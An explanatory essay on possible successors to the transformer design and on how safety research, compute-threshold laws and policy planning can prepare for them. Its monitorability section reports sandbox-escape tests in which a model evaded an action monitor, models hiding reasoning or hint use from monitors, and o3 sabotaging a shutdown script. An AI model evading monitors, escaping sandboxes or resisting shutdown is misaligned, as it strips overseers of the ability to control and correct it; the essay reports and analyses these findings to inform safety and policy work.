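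These studies grade only what forecasters wrote down, which is their most serious problem as evidence about predicting unconceived inventions. Kott and Perconti call this a "far more profound limitation" than their difficulties with grading.

An ordinary accuracy study can rank a forecaster who foresaw less change well above one who foresaw more. Suppose a forecaster lists 100 inventions and 80 of them arrive on time, for a score of 80%. In the same period, someone invents a machine that was not on the list. Give each of the 80 inventions an importance of 1 and the machine an importance of 120, and assume nothing else important appears. The forecaster foresaw 80/(80 + 120), or 40%, of the change. A second forecaster also lists 100 inventions and gets only 50 right, but one of them is the machine. That forecaster scores 50% but foresaw (49 + 120)/200, or about 85%, of the change.

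The importance figures are invented, and anyone assigning real ones would do so with hindsight. Grading only omissions would also reward people for listing everything they could think of. A fair study would count both false predictions and omissions. Researchers would find the omissions by listing inventions that proved important and searching earlier forecasts for each one.

In 1937, the US government report *Technological Trends and National Policy* listed inventions likely to have major social effects, including air conditioning, plastics, synthetic rubber and television. Most of the list holds up well, but it left out radar, antibiotics, jet engines and nuclear power, all of which became important within about twenty years. The British had demonstrated radar in 1935 but kept it secret. Alexander Fleming had described penicillin in 1929, though few people had followed it up, and Frank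 Whittle first ran his jet engine in 1937. Better-informed forecasters could have included the first three, but nuclear power depends on the splitting of uranium, which scientists did not discover until December 1938.

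## Which departures from today's design are already being built?

Engineers have built working versions of several departures from today's AI design, and a few are in commercial use. Most change only one or two layers of the design, so a single system could combine several of them.

### Reasoning without words

A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, which limits how much it can work out before producing the next one. Researchers call this limit the model's depth (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). To solve a harder problem, today's models write down an intermediate result, read it back and continue. In latent reasoning, a model carries out such steps in its internal numerical states. The usual way to build this is to send the output of some layers back through the same layers several times. This looping adds depth without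 adding parameters.

Earlier methods for reasoning without written steps matched written reasoning only in very small models. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, came close with a model of 3 billion parameters. Their method, LOTUS, places 150 blank positions between a question and its answer and refines them all together in six loops. During training, they compare the final state at each position with the matching token of a written solution, so the positions come to hold the reasoning steps. On school mathematics problems the model scored 70.0%, against 71.5% for the same network trained to write its steps out. It finished its reasoning 2.5 times as fast as that network, or 6.9 times as fast when the written steps were full sentences.

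LOTUS learned from written solutions, so it doesn't show that a network could learn to reason this way without them. The problems were also short, with 99% needing six steps or fewer.

Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026) went further in *BDH-CQ* and replaced the transformer as well. Their system, from the company Pathway, updates a memory as it reads worked examples of a puzzle, then loops to solve a new one. With only 150 million parameters, it solved 29.5% of a public set of ARC-AGI puzzles at a computed cost of $0.0007 per puzzle. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, on a low reasoning setting, solved 34.2% at about 11 times the cost. The comparison favors Pathway because it trained its system only on this kind of puzzle and counted only the cost of running its chips, while Luna's cost is based on the price OpenAI charges. Pathway's system also failed abruptly on larger problems. It could almost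 always sort five bars by height, but with eight bars it got only one answer in 24 right.

Looped models are now on the market. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes a model for laptops that runs its middle layers three times for every token. The model solved 48.2% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a programming test, more than any other openly released model with fewer than 100 billion parameters. The company also built a research version with an adjustable number of loops. When this version worked without written reasoning, its time horizon rose from 16 seconds with one pass to 37 seconds with three. Extra passes didn't help it recall facts, because a network stores facts mainly in its parameters. With more loops, it wrote shorter chains of reasoning that people could still read.

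Looping may have reached frontier models too. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved GPT-6 Astra but left less of its thinking visible. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, treats the looped design as a rumour. He notes that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later set of puzzles on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. Looping can't explain all of this gain, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also mentions "big bets" on pretraining and reinforcement learning. 新浪网's *Loop大爆发！中国团队打响AI架构翻身仗* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Zhipu released a looped transformer, GLM-5.4, in November.

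Looping changes the architecture and moves some reasoning out of written text, which makes that reasoning harder for people to check. Developers can keep the rest of the current design.

### Replacing most of the attention

Another large model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, uses full attention in only a quarter of its layers, nearly the same proportion as Kimi K3. The rest use Gated DeltaNet, a fixed-size memory closely related to Kimi Delta Attention, so the memory that grows with the text is about a quarter of what it would be with full attention throughout.

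Alibaba reports that the largest of the first Qwen3.5 models generates text 8.6 times as fast as its previous flagship with 32,000 tokens of context, and 19 times as fast with 256,000. Some of the gain comes from the new model being smaller. But its speed advantage more than doubles with the longer context, as we would expect if replacing full attention were also a large part of the reason.

MiniMax, another Chinese company, used a hybrid in its M1 model in 2025 but went back to full attention for M2 a few months later. Its researchers had found that hybrids could match full attention on standard tests, yet do worse at larger scale on problems that need several linked steps of reasoning. Hybrids change only the architecture, and developers still disagree about how much full attention they can remove without hurting performance.

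### Writing a whole passage at once

Most language models write from left to right, one token at a time. A text diffusion model works on a whole passage at once. To train one, developers hide a random share of the tokens in a text, sometimes nearly all of them, and the network learns to predict what is missing. To write, the model starts with every token hidden, predicts them all, keeps the predictions it is most confident about, and repeats this for the rest. If it keeps 20 tokens at each step, a passage of 1,000 tokens takes 50 steps instead of 1,000.

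Diffusion language models are fast but not yet especially capable. Google DeepMind's experimental Gemini Diffusion, from May 2025, produced about 1,479 tokens a second. It nearly matched a small conventional Gemini model on a basic programming test (89.6% against 90.2%) but fell well behind on difficult science questions (40.4% against 56.5%). In February 2026 the start-up Inception released Mercury 2, a diffusion model that reasons before it answers, and reported that it produces about 1,000 tokens a second.

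Text diffusion could become more attractive if developers run short of human writing. Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues found in 2025 that diffusion models can keep learning from the same text over many more repetitions than conventional models can. Each repetition hides different tokens, so the network has new predictions to make. Text diffusion changes the learning method, but the network is usually still a transformer.

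### Learning that continues in use

One way to let a model learn after release is to keep adjusting its weights. In December 2025 Arnuv Tandon and colleagues described a 3-billion-parameter model that trains on whatever it is reading, predicting each next token and using its errors to adjust some of its weights. On texts of 128,000 tokens it ran 2.7 times as fast as a model with full attention and predicted the text about as well. It was much worse at finding a single detail in a long document, because it compresses what it reads. The weight changes last only until it starts a new text.

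Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT tried to make the changes last. Their system, SEAL, reads a passage, writes its own notes on it, and trains on those notes. It then answered 47.0% of questions correctly without seeing the passage, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But as it learned one passage after another, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones. Researchers have known about this problem, called *catastrophic forgetting*, since the 1980s. Until someone solves it, a model that learns from every conversation may lose abilities its developers have already tested. Continual learning is a change in when a system learns, so developers could combine it with almost any architecture.

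### Predicting the physical world

Yann LeCun's alternative to language models learns from video. His method hides part of a recording and turns both the visible and the hidden parts into lists of numbers that describe their main features. The network then learns to predict the hidden part's features from the visible part's. These features can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as how every leaf on a tree will move, so the network doesn't have to predict them.

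LeCun and his colleagues at Meta used this method for V-JEPA 2, which they published in June 2025. They trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. To choose a movement, the system predicts the results of many possible ones and picks the one that should bring the scene closest to a picture of the goal. In laboratories that were not in its training data, the arm picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%. People still had to supply the goal pictures, and the results depended on where they put the camera. V-JEPA 2 differs from today's design in learning from observation instead of human writing, but it is still built from transformers.

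Neural operators make physical predictions by learning to turn one whole function into another, such as the temperature everywhere on Earth now into the temperature everywhere six hours from now. Ordinary networks instead turn one fixed-length list of numbers into another. The best-known type of neural operator, from 2020, breaks its input into waves, multiplies the longer waves by learned weights, and recombines them. Because the weights apply to waves rather than grid points, developers can train the network on a coarse grid and use it on a finer one.

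Nvidia's FourCastNet 3, from 2025, uses neural operators to make a 15-day global weather forecast in about a minute on one chip. Its developers found it more accurate than a leading physics-based system and about 60 times as fast. It differs from language models in role as well as architecture, because it can't converse or write programs. For now, neural operators compete with simulation software more than with language models.

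### Collectives of AI agents

A large collective could be a new kind of system even if every member were an ordinary language model. Genewein and colleagues give several reasons why it might be able to do things that no member could. Members can specialise and divide up a problem that is too large for one model's context. They can also exchange information very quickly. An AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, so the group would need fewer layers of management than a human company.

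Simply running more agents can also help. If one agent has a 10% chance of solving a problem and the answers are easy to check, 20 independent attempts have an 88% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁰). But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts are not independent. Genewein and colleagues say it is an open question how much a group of identical language models can gain by working together.

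Early results from groups of agents depend heavily on the task. In December 2025, researchers from Google and MIT compared 180 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents. A group with a central coordinator did 81% better than a single agent at financial analysis, which is easy to divide into parts. On planning tasks in which each step depends on the last, every kind of group did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

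A collective can also reach conclusions that most of its members reject. Genewein and colleagues draw on a theory of group agents by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who discuss cases like this one. Three AI agents run a company that launches a product only if it is both safe and profitable.

| Agent | Is it safe? | Is it profitable? | Should we launch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
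| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company's software takes a vote on each of the first two questions and applies the rule, it launches the product, although two of the three agents think it shouldn't.

Something similar could happen with aims. Suppose a company's purchasing agent only tries to cut costs, its sales agent only tries to sell more, and its budgeting software gives more computing power to whichever departments earned the most last month. The company will tend to expand as if it wanted to, though none of its agents aims to expand it. Genewein and colleagues admit that such effects are poorly understood, and the examples here show only that they are possible.

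### Where people and money went in 2026

In *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, Dubach quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling students he would bet that a new architecture will bring as big a gain as transformers brought over LSTMs. In June 2026, OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, who had been co-leading Google's Gemini models (Moyo, *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer*, 2026). He became head of architecture research (新浪网, *Transformer之父NoamShazeer离开谷歌加入OpenAI*, 2026) and will both look for new architectures and keep improving the transformer (龙, *谷歌天才研究员Shazeer跳槽OpenAI，被誉为“Transformer之父*).

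Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, left after seven years and founded Core Automation. In an interview reported by 许, in *前OpenAI研究副总裁：人类研究员的时间还剩2年，整个AI研究迅速走向自动化*, he calls the transformer the bottleneck on progress. He thinks it has survived partly because testing each alternative meant writing difficult code and then winning approval to try it at scale. AI agents now make that code easier to write, and he hopes to cut some experiments from a month to a day. He aims to build a model that learns from its users. Full-scale tests are still expensive, however, and Tworek, who can't outspend OpenAI, has an obvious reason to believe that architecture matters more than spending.

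LeCun left Meta and started AMI Labs to develop world models, and the company raised about $1 billion in March 2026. In August, Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who had worked on neural operators at Nvidia, and Benedikt Jenik unveiled the first model from their company, Accelerated Understanding. Business Standard's *Anima Anandkumar bets on physical AI to solve science's hardest problems* (2026) describes their models as simulators of physical processes that could speed up research. AsiaOne's *The AI founders who walked away from Bezos-backed Prometheus to model* (2026) reports that the two had earlier been candidates to lead Project Prometheus, an AI company backed by Jeff Bezos. Prometheus later raised $12 billion. They had turned down an offer that included up to 35% of the company between them, according to 何 (2026) in *輝達前研究員Anima Anandkumar 捨棄貝佐斯鉅額投資 投身物理 AI 研發*.

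何 also reports that, according to the company, its model took in 5 trillion data points in a single query, about 5 million times what leading language models usually accept. But a data point is not comparable to a word. A detailed global weather record, with about 75 million values every six hours, would reach 5 trillion in 46 years, and most of those values would differ little from their neighbours. The figure shows that the model can handle very large physical simulations, but not that it understands 5 million times as much as a language model.

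All these people are backing ideas that already have names. Their decisions are evidence that well-informed researchers doubt the transformer will last, but they disagree about what should replace it.

### The bet on the transformer

Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush made a public bet on whether, as Manifold records the terms, a "Transformer-like model" will still have the best results on most language benchmarks on January 1, 2027. Frankle bet that it will and Rush that it will not.

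With less than four weeks left, Frankle looks very likely to win. Nobody has shown that any leading model works without attention, and a looped transformer is still plainly transformer-like. The Manifold forecast of 64% dates from April 2026 and the Metaculus forecast of 98% from October 2025, so both are of little use now, and only 19 people contributed to the Metaculus one.

Hybrids could cause an argument. One trader on Manifold asked how the bet would treat Jamba, a 2024 model that uses attention in one of every eight layers and Mamba in the others. The phrase "Transformer-like" doesn't settle the question. A separate Manifold market, *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, has a stricter definition, under which a model is a transformer if attention layers pass most of the information between tokens. Linear attention, the family of fixed-memory methods that includes Kimi Delta Attention,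 counts as attention under this definition.

By that definition, all 93 layers of Kimi K3 count as attention, so K3 is a transformer. If only full attention counted, 24 of the 93 layers (26%) would qualify, and K3 would not be a transformer. The broader definition could even include Mamba, because its creators, Tri Dao and Albert Gu, showed in 2024 that a version of it is mathematically equivalent to a form of linear attention. If that equivalence were enough, Rush could hardly have won the bet.

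The bet also covers only architecture. A system that learned from every conversation, or a collective with aims of its own, could be a much bigger change than K3, and Frankle could still win.

### Is the successor on the list?

These designs are varied, but people have already thought of all of them. We can't infer from their variety how many workable designs people have missed, since the list would look the same whether they had missed none or a thousand. The ages of the ideas are more informative.

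| Design | An early version | Furthest use by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Looped transformers | 2018 | Commercial language models |
| Fixed memory updated by differences | 2021 | Some of the largest open models |
| Text diffusion | 2021 | Smaller, fast commercial models |
| Adjusting weights during use | 2019 | Research models |
| Predicting features of video | 2022 | Research robots |
| Neural operators | 2019 | Weather forecasting |
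| Programs that bid for one another's tasks | 1980 | Research on markets of AI agents |

Every idea in the table is at least four years old, which fits the long delays between publication and use in earlier AI advances. Whatever replaces the current design within the next few years has therefore probably already been published, and it may well be one of these ideas or a combination of them. But the same delays mean that a list of designs being built will always consist of older ideas, even if someone has just published a better one.

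Earlier lists of promising ideas give a reason for caution. In a 2015 review of deep learning in *Nature*, LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton predicted that recurrent networks would understand documents much better once they learned to attend to one part at a time. They were right about attention, but the transformer, introduced two years later, used it without a recurrent network. In 2016 a panel organised by Stanford University listed eleven active areas of AI research, including deep learning, natural language processing and neuromorphic computing. It did not single out large networks that learn to predict text.

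Both lists included important parts of the design that won but not the arrangement that made it work. Two lists chosen with hindsight can't show how often this happens, and neither was meant to name every possible successor. But if today's candidates have the same gap, the next design could use looping, a fixed-size memory and lasting learning, and still depend on combining them in a way nobody has tried.

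## How can safety research, laws and plans prepare for an unforeseen design?

The next leading AI design may combine published ideas in a way that nobody has tried, but safety researchers and lawmakers have to start work before they see it. Many of their methods depend on features of today's systems that a later design could lack. Researchers read models' written reasoning and study the insides of transformers, and regulators decide which models to supervise partly by the number of operations used to train them.

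### Safety research after a change of design

In the 1890s New York had more than 100,000 horses, and the flies around their manure helped spread typhoid. A sensible engineer might have spent a career getting rid of the manure. Cars then solved the problem by replacing the horses, but they brought exhaust fumes and made drunk drivers far more dangerous. In 2018 this history was used to argue that a new AI design could remove the safety problems researchers are working on now, or could leave a problem in place and make their solutions useless. For example, horses and cars can both run people over, but airbags would not have helped with a runaway horse.

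The arrival of language models soon partly tested the argument. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do a backflip by having people compare about 900 pairs of short video clips. Five years later OpenAI used essentially the same method to turn GPT-3 into a model that follows instructions. Also in 2017, Jan Leike and colleagues published a set of small grid worlds in which an agent could, for example, disable its own off switch. Few people test language models in those worlds, but OpenAI's o3 showed the same problem when it sabotaged a shutdown script. The training method and the shutdown problem therefore both carried over to language models, though the original test for the problem mostly did not. The change in design was fairly mild, however, since both kinds of system are neural networks that learn through small corrections to their weights.

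Some researchers reply that safety work also influences which designs developers choose, because it can show that one kind of system is easier to control than another. If so, it would be a mistake to work only on methods that suit every possible AI system, since those methods can't use the internal workings of any particular one. Human feedback partly supports this reply. Developers built their training around it, but they had a commercial reason to, because it made models more useful as well as better behaved.

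### Looking inside other kinds of network

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network's internal numbers represent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that they have developed and tested their methods mostly on transformers that write one token at a time. This work has not addressed some questions about Mamba and similar networks, such as how to trace a cause through a running memory that changes at every step. Researchers understand even less about how diffusion models work internally.

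The most encouraging evidence comes from *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026), which compares Mamba with a transformer called Pythia. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, extra networks that rewrite a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. One feature might respond to dates and another to legal language. For each Mamba feature, they looked for the Pythia feature that overlapped with it most. They measured overlap as the number of tokens that activate both features, divided by the number that activate at least one. If a Mamba feature responds to 100 tokens, a Pythia feature responds to 120, and 80 tokens activate both, the overlap is 80/140, or 57%.

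Nearly all the features matched, and the researchers concluded that methods for transformers would probably work on Mamba too. But Pythia's list had 32,768 features and Mamba's only 12,288, so a Mamba feature could match one of Pythia's by chance, as the researchers acknowledge. The networks were also tiny. Judging by the sizes of the lists, they represented each token with only 768 and 512 numbers. Both had learned from human writing, which may be why they had similar features. A network that learned from a robot's touch sensors might have no feature for dates.

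Researchers may find familiar features in a new design and still be unable to use them. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that interpretability has led to few practical improvements in state-space models such as Mamba, although researchers have several effective ways of steering transformers.

### Losing sight of the reasoning

Today's models write out much of their reasoning in text called a *chain of thought*, or CoT, which makes it easier to see what they are doing. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues pointed out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that developers can search this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They warned that this opportunity was fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that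 developers now typically have one AI agent check another's actions and written reasoning.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests leading models before their release, defines *monitorability* in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In May 2026 the institute published *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, which used 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight of AI was likely to change. By December the institute had results from its own tests, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some properties that make oversight possible were weakening faster than they had anticipated.

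One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out its working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no earlier model tested had got past about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers a wider range of tasks and estimates that the figure is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had used data up to April 2026 to predict that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade, but Astra reached those levels within months.

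In another AISI test, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. The institute tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos's escape attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. As 凤凰网 explains, the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos refused to try, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complicated actions. Watching actions should work for a wider range of designs than reading reasoning, but these results suggest it is not yet a reliable substitute.

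OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without visible text when their pretraining has given them a lower *perplexity*. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average penalty for predicting text. A penalty of 0.7 gives a perplexity of about 2, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Some changes of architecture also improved reasoning without visible text. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collects further evidence for the link with perplexity and asks every leading developer to publish its own figures.

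Pretraining mainly aims to lower perplexity, so developers could lose the ability to see a model's reasoning just by improving the current design.

Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also give models more control over what they write in their reasoning. In March 2026 OpenAI published a reassuring study of this ability, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. By December AISI found that recent models were better at leaving out specified content when told to, though they still had trouble doing this consistently over tens of thousands of words.

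Many people suspected that Astra's hidden reasoning came from its rumoured looped design. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) tested small looped models in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*. They gave a model a hint containing the right answer, told it to hide its use of the hint, and had a second model check the written reasoning for signs that the hint was used. Suppose the model answers 20% of questions correctly without hints and 80% with them. At least 60 of every 80 correct answers, or 75%, must be due to the hints. If the second model detects a hint's influence in 60% of the correct answers, the monitorability score is 0.60/0.75, or 80%.

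When Wang and colleagues doubled the loops in a model with 1.4 billion parameters from four to eight, its score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic problems and from 40.8% to 23.6% on science problems. More loops made little consistent difference on five of the eight kinds of task. Overall, looped models were no harder to monitor than ordinary ones of similar size or depth. The loops therefore may not explain much of the change in Astra, although such a small model is weak evidence about one of the most capable systems in the world.

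Developers may be able to reverse some of the loss of monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to include as much information as possible about its final output in its written reasoning. The method restored much of the monitorability in models that had lost it, and also made ordinary models' behaviour easier to predict.

Whether developers use such methods depends on what they are willing to give up. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was among the roughly forty researchers who wrote the 2025 warning with Korbak. They had asked developers to report monitorability and to weigh it when deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in Astra's monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability"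 has tumbled for its new Astra model*, but released it anyway. Safety research seems to have influenced what OpenAI measured more than what it built.

### Laws that count computation

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's main law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Ten thousand H100 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach the European threshold in 29 days and the Californian one in about 290.

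Lawmakers based the thresholds on training computation because developers can estimate it before training begins and because a high threshold spares small companies. Computation is a poorer guide to a model's ability when algorithms improve quickly. According to Jared Kaplan, most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 fell below California's threshold. Anthropic still has duties in California if it has trained even one model above the threshold, but the requirement to publish a report with each new frontier model would not cover the smaller ones.

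If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take fewer than 10²⁵ in about two years and one month. At six times a year, the same drop will happen in less than 16 months. An equally capable successor to a system that California regulates now could then fall below even the European threshold.

Both thresholds also depend on the assumption that a model's training ends. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10²⁴ operations to train a system, which then keeps learning from its users, using 10²² operations a day. After 200 days it reaches the European threshold, although nobody has decided to train a larger model. Regulators would have to decide whether the later learning counts toward the threshold, and whether the company must repeat its safety tests.

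A collective of models could stay below both thresholds. If a company trains 20 specialist models with 9 × 10²⁴ operations each, the group uses 1.8 × 10²⁶ in total, but no single model passes even the lower threshold. Some analog chips may have no meaningful number of operations to count.

### Other ways to decide what to regulate

A law could apply to any system with a dangerous ability, however the system works. Sarma and colleagues recommend this for security and safety, since a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody is selling it. But such abilities are hard to measure. They point out that MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, became much less useful in about three years, as the leading score rose from about 43% in 2020 to 86% in 2023. In one study, GPT-4 guessed a missing answer option 57% of the time, which suggests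 that it may have seen the questions in training. Someone also has to think of a dangerous ability before anyone can test for it, and a new design may not be able to take the existing tests.

Rules could instead apply to the developer. California already places extra duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in 2025 for making the developer, rather than the model, the main object of regulation. Such rules would cover a large company's next system even if it worked in a completely new way. But a revenue threshold could miss a small company with a radically cheaper design, and revenue is a poor guide to what a research company can build. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars before it had a product to sell.

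A technology-neutral definition of AI does not name any method. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, listed machine learning, logic-based methods and statistical methods in an annex. The final law covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. This definition could include nearly every design discussed so far, but also a lot of ordinary software, and the Commission later had to publish guidance on which simple programs it leaves out. A definition this broad also can't identify the few systems that need the strictest supervision, so lawmakers need another test for those.

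Europe has partly combined these approaches. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on the basis of its abilities or number of users, and can change the threshold without a new law. From 2027, officials in California must recommend updates to their state's definitions every year. TNW reports that developers that sign the EU's code of practice must send regulators five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant test. Almost any AI system has inputs and outputs, so this requirement should still work after most changes of design, although five samples are too few to reveal rare failures.

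### Choosing a plan that fails least

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed *robust decision-making* for planners who cannot agree on how likely different futures are. The planners start with a policy and use a computer to simulate how it would do in hundreds or thousands of futures. They look for what the bad cases have in common, change the policy and test it again. Water agencies in the western United States have used the method to prepare for drought.

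The table below uses invented scores from 0 to 10 to illustrate how well each policy protects the public. "General capacity" means having skilled testers, a system for reporting accidents, and the legal power to change rules quickly.

| Policy | Current design, scaled up | Systems that never stop learning | Large collectives | None of these | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rules for today's models | 9 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
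| Rules for constant learners | 5 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| General capacity | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 |

A policy's *regret* in a given future is the best score any of the policies gets in that future minus the policy's own score. For example, if systems never stop learning, rules for today's models score 4 and the best policy scores 9, so those rules have a regret of 5. General capacity has the smallest maximum regret, even though it is not the best policy in either of the first two futures.

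A planner willing to use probabilities might choose differently. With chances of 60%, 15%, 10% and 15% for the four futures, rules for today's models score about 6.5 on average and general capacity about 5.9. If the other three futures keep the same relative chances, general capacity scores higher on average only if the current design has less than a 50% chance.

The "none of these" scores are the hardest to defend, because nobody can simulate a future they can't describe. But general capacity would have the smallest maximum regret even if it scored only 1 in that column. Lowering its score for the current design from 6 to 4, however, would make rules for constant learners the choice. The result in this table therefore depends more on how much general preparation gives up if the current design continues than on how much it helps if an unforeseen one appears.

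Steele and Stefánsson give an example, based on Australian history, of a table without such a column. An imaginary conservationist has to decide whether to release a moth to control the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. Her table has two possible futures, one in which the moth eats the cactus and one in which it doesn't. She has not considered that the moth might become a pest and eat native plants. In the 1920s, the real moth did destroy the cactus, but other species introduced to Australia caused serious harm.

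Her table also omits some available policies, such as using a chemical that kills only the cactus. A "none of these" column would remind her to expect surprises, but it would not help her think of the missing policies. Someone planning for AI could make the same mistake by comparing only ways to regulate models, when it might be easier to protect whatever a dangerous model could attack.

### Knowing when to change the plan

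Sarma and colleagues advise governments to decide beforehand which events will make them reconsider their policies. They suggest two such *reassessment triggers*: AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. The first trigger may be close. If GPT-6 Astra can complete half of tasks that take a working week, and that task length doubles every 3.6 months, a model should be able to complete half of three-week tasks about six months after Astra's release.

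Both triggers concern what AI can do, so a new design that began with modest abilities would not set them off. A government could add triggers for changes in how systems work, such as a leading developer releasing a model that carries what it learns from one user to the next, or official testers finding that they can't run their usual tests on a new system. A sharp fall in monitorability would also be a good trigger, and Astra would have set it off.

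Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, argued in *Driving in the Dark* (2011) that defence planners should try to predict better but also assume that their predictions will often be wrong. He advised them to shorten the time between planning equipment and using it, build more of it for short-term use, prefer equipment that people can adapt, and keep several competing approaches going. For AI laws, this would favour rules that expire or come up for review every two years over detailed rules meant to last for twenty. Frequent changes make it harder for companies to plan, however, and give regulators less time to learn how well each rule works.

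Sarma and colleagues apply similar reasoning to public spending. They think expertise, the ability to test systems, ways of tracking trends, and forums for international coordination would be useful even after a paradigm shift, because none of them depends on a particular architecture. They also warn that some preparations take years and have to start before there is clear evidence of a problem. A government might reasonably wait for job losses before paying out more unemployment support, but it would need to build the payment system beforehand. If very capable AI arrives within a few years, many of these investments will not be ready in time.

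### Protecting what AI could harm

People can make society better able to withstand and recover from the damage AI systems do, instead of controlling the systems themselves. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call this resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. If so, institutions will have time to adapt, provided people reform them.

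Resilience suits unforeseen designs because it often works regardless of what caused the damage. A company that makes DNA to order can check each order for dangerous sequences, whether they came from a transformer, some unknown design or a human chemist. A hospital with offline copies of its records can recover from an attack by any kind of software.

This approach is weakest against harm that comes too fast or is too large to recover from. Paul Christiano said in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and nobody could restore a backup after a takeover. The expectation of slow change may also be wrong in some industries. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the philosopher Seth Lazar points out that software companies can send a new model to billions of people in an ordinary update, and that many start-ups have already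 built products for models that do not exist yet. He expects AI to spread slowly in some areas and almost overnight in others.

### Is it worth preparing for the unknown?

Lazar's essay mainly defends *anticipatory ethics*, which tries to identify a technology's moral problems while the technology can still be changed. Critics have objected that taking such speculation seriously helps companies advertise their products and distracts from harm people are suffering now. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made a similar complaint about nanotechnology in 2007. He said that people speculating about it would begin with an "if" and soon treat it as a fact that called for action.

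The predictions have often been poor. Lazar mentions early warnings that the internet would trap people in "filter bubbles", where they would meet only opinions they already held, and later ones that AI-made content would destroy democratic institutions on its own. Neither accounted for how much a technology's effects depend on the society that uses it. Sarma and colleagues add that too much preparation does harm that is easy to overlook. Strict rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, and nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. If a small chance of catastrophe justifies a precaution, it can justify almost any amount of spending.

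Lazar replies that early warnings can also look wrong because people acted on them. Researchers showed that careless use of machine learning would discriminate against disadvantaged groups, and he thinks the harm has been smaller than they feared partly because they spoke up. It is hard to know how much credit they deserve. He also recommends conditional claims instead of outright predictions. One example is that if AI agents become reliable and a few large platforms control them, power will tend to become more concentrated. Such a claim can guide a decision even if nobody knows whether the agents will be reliable.

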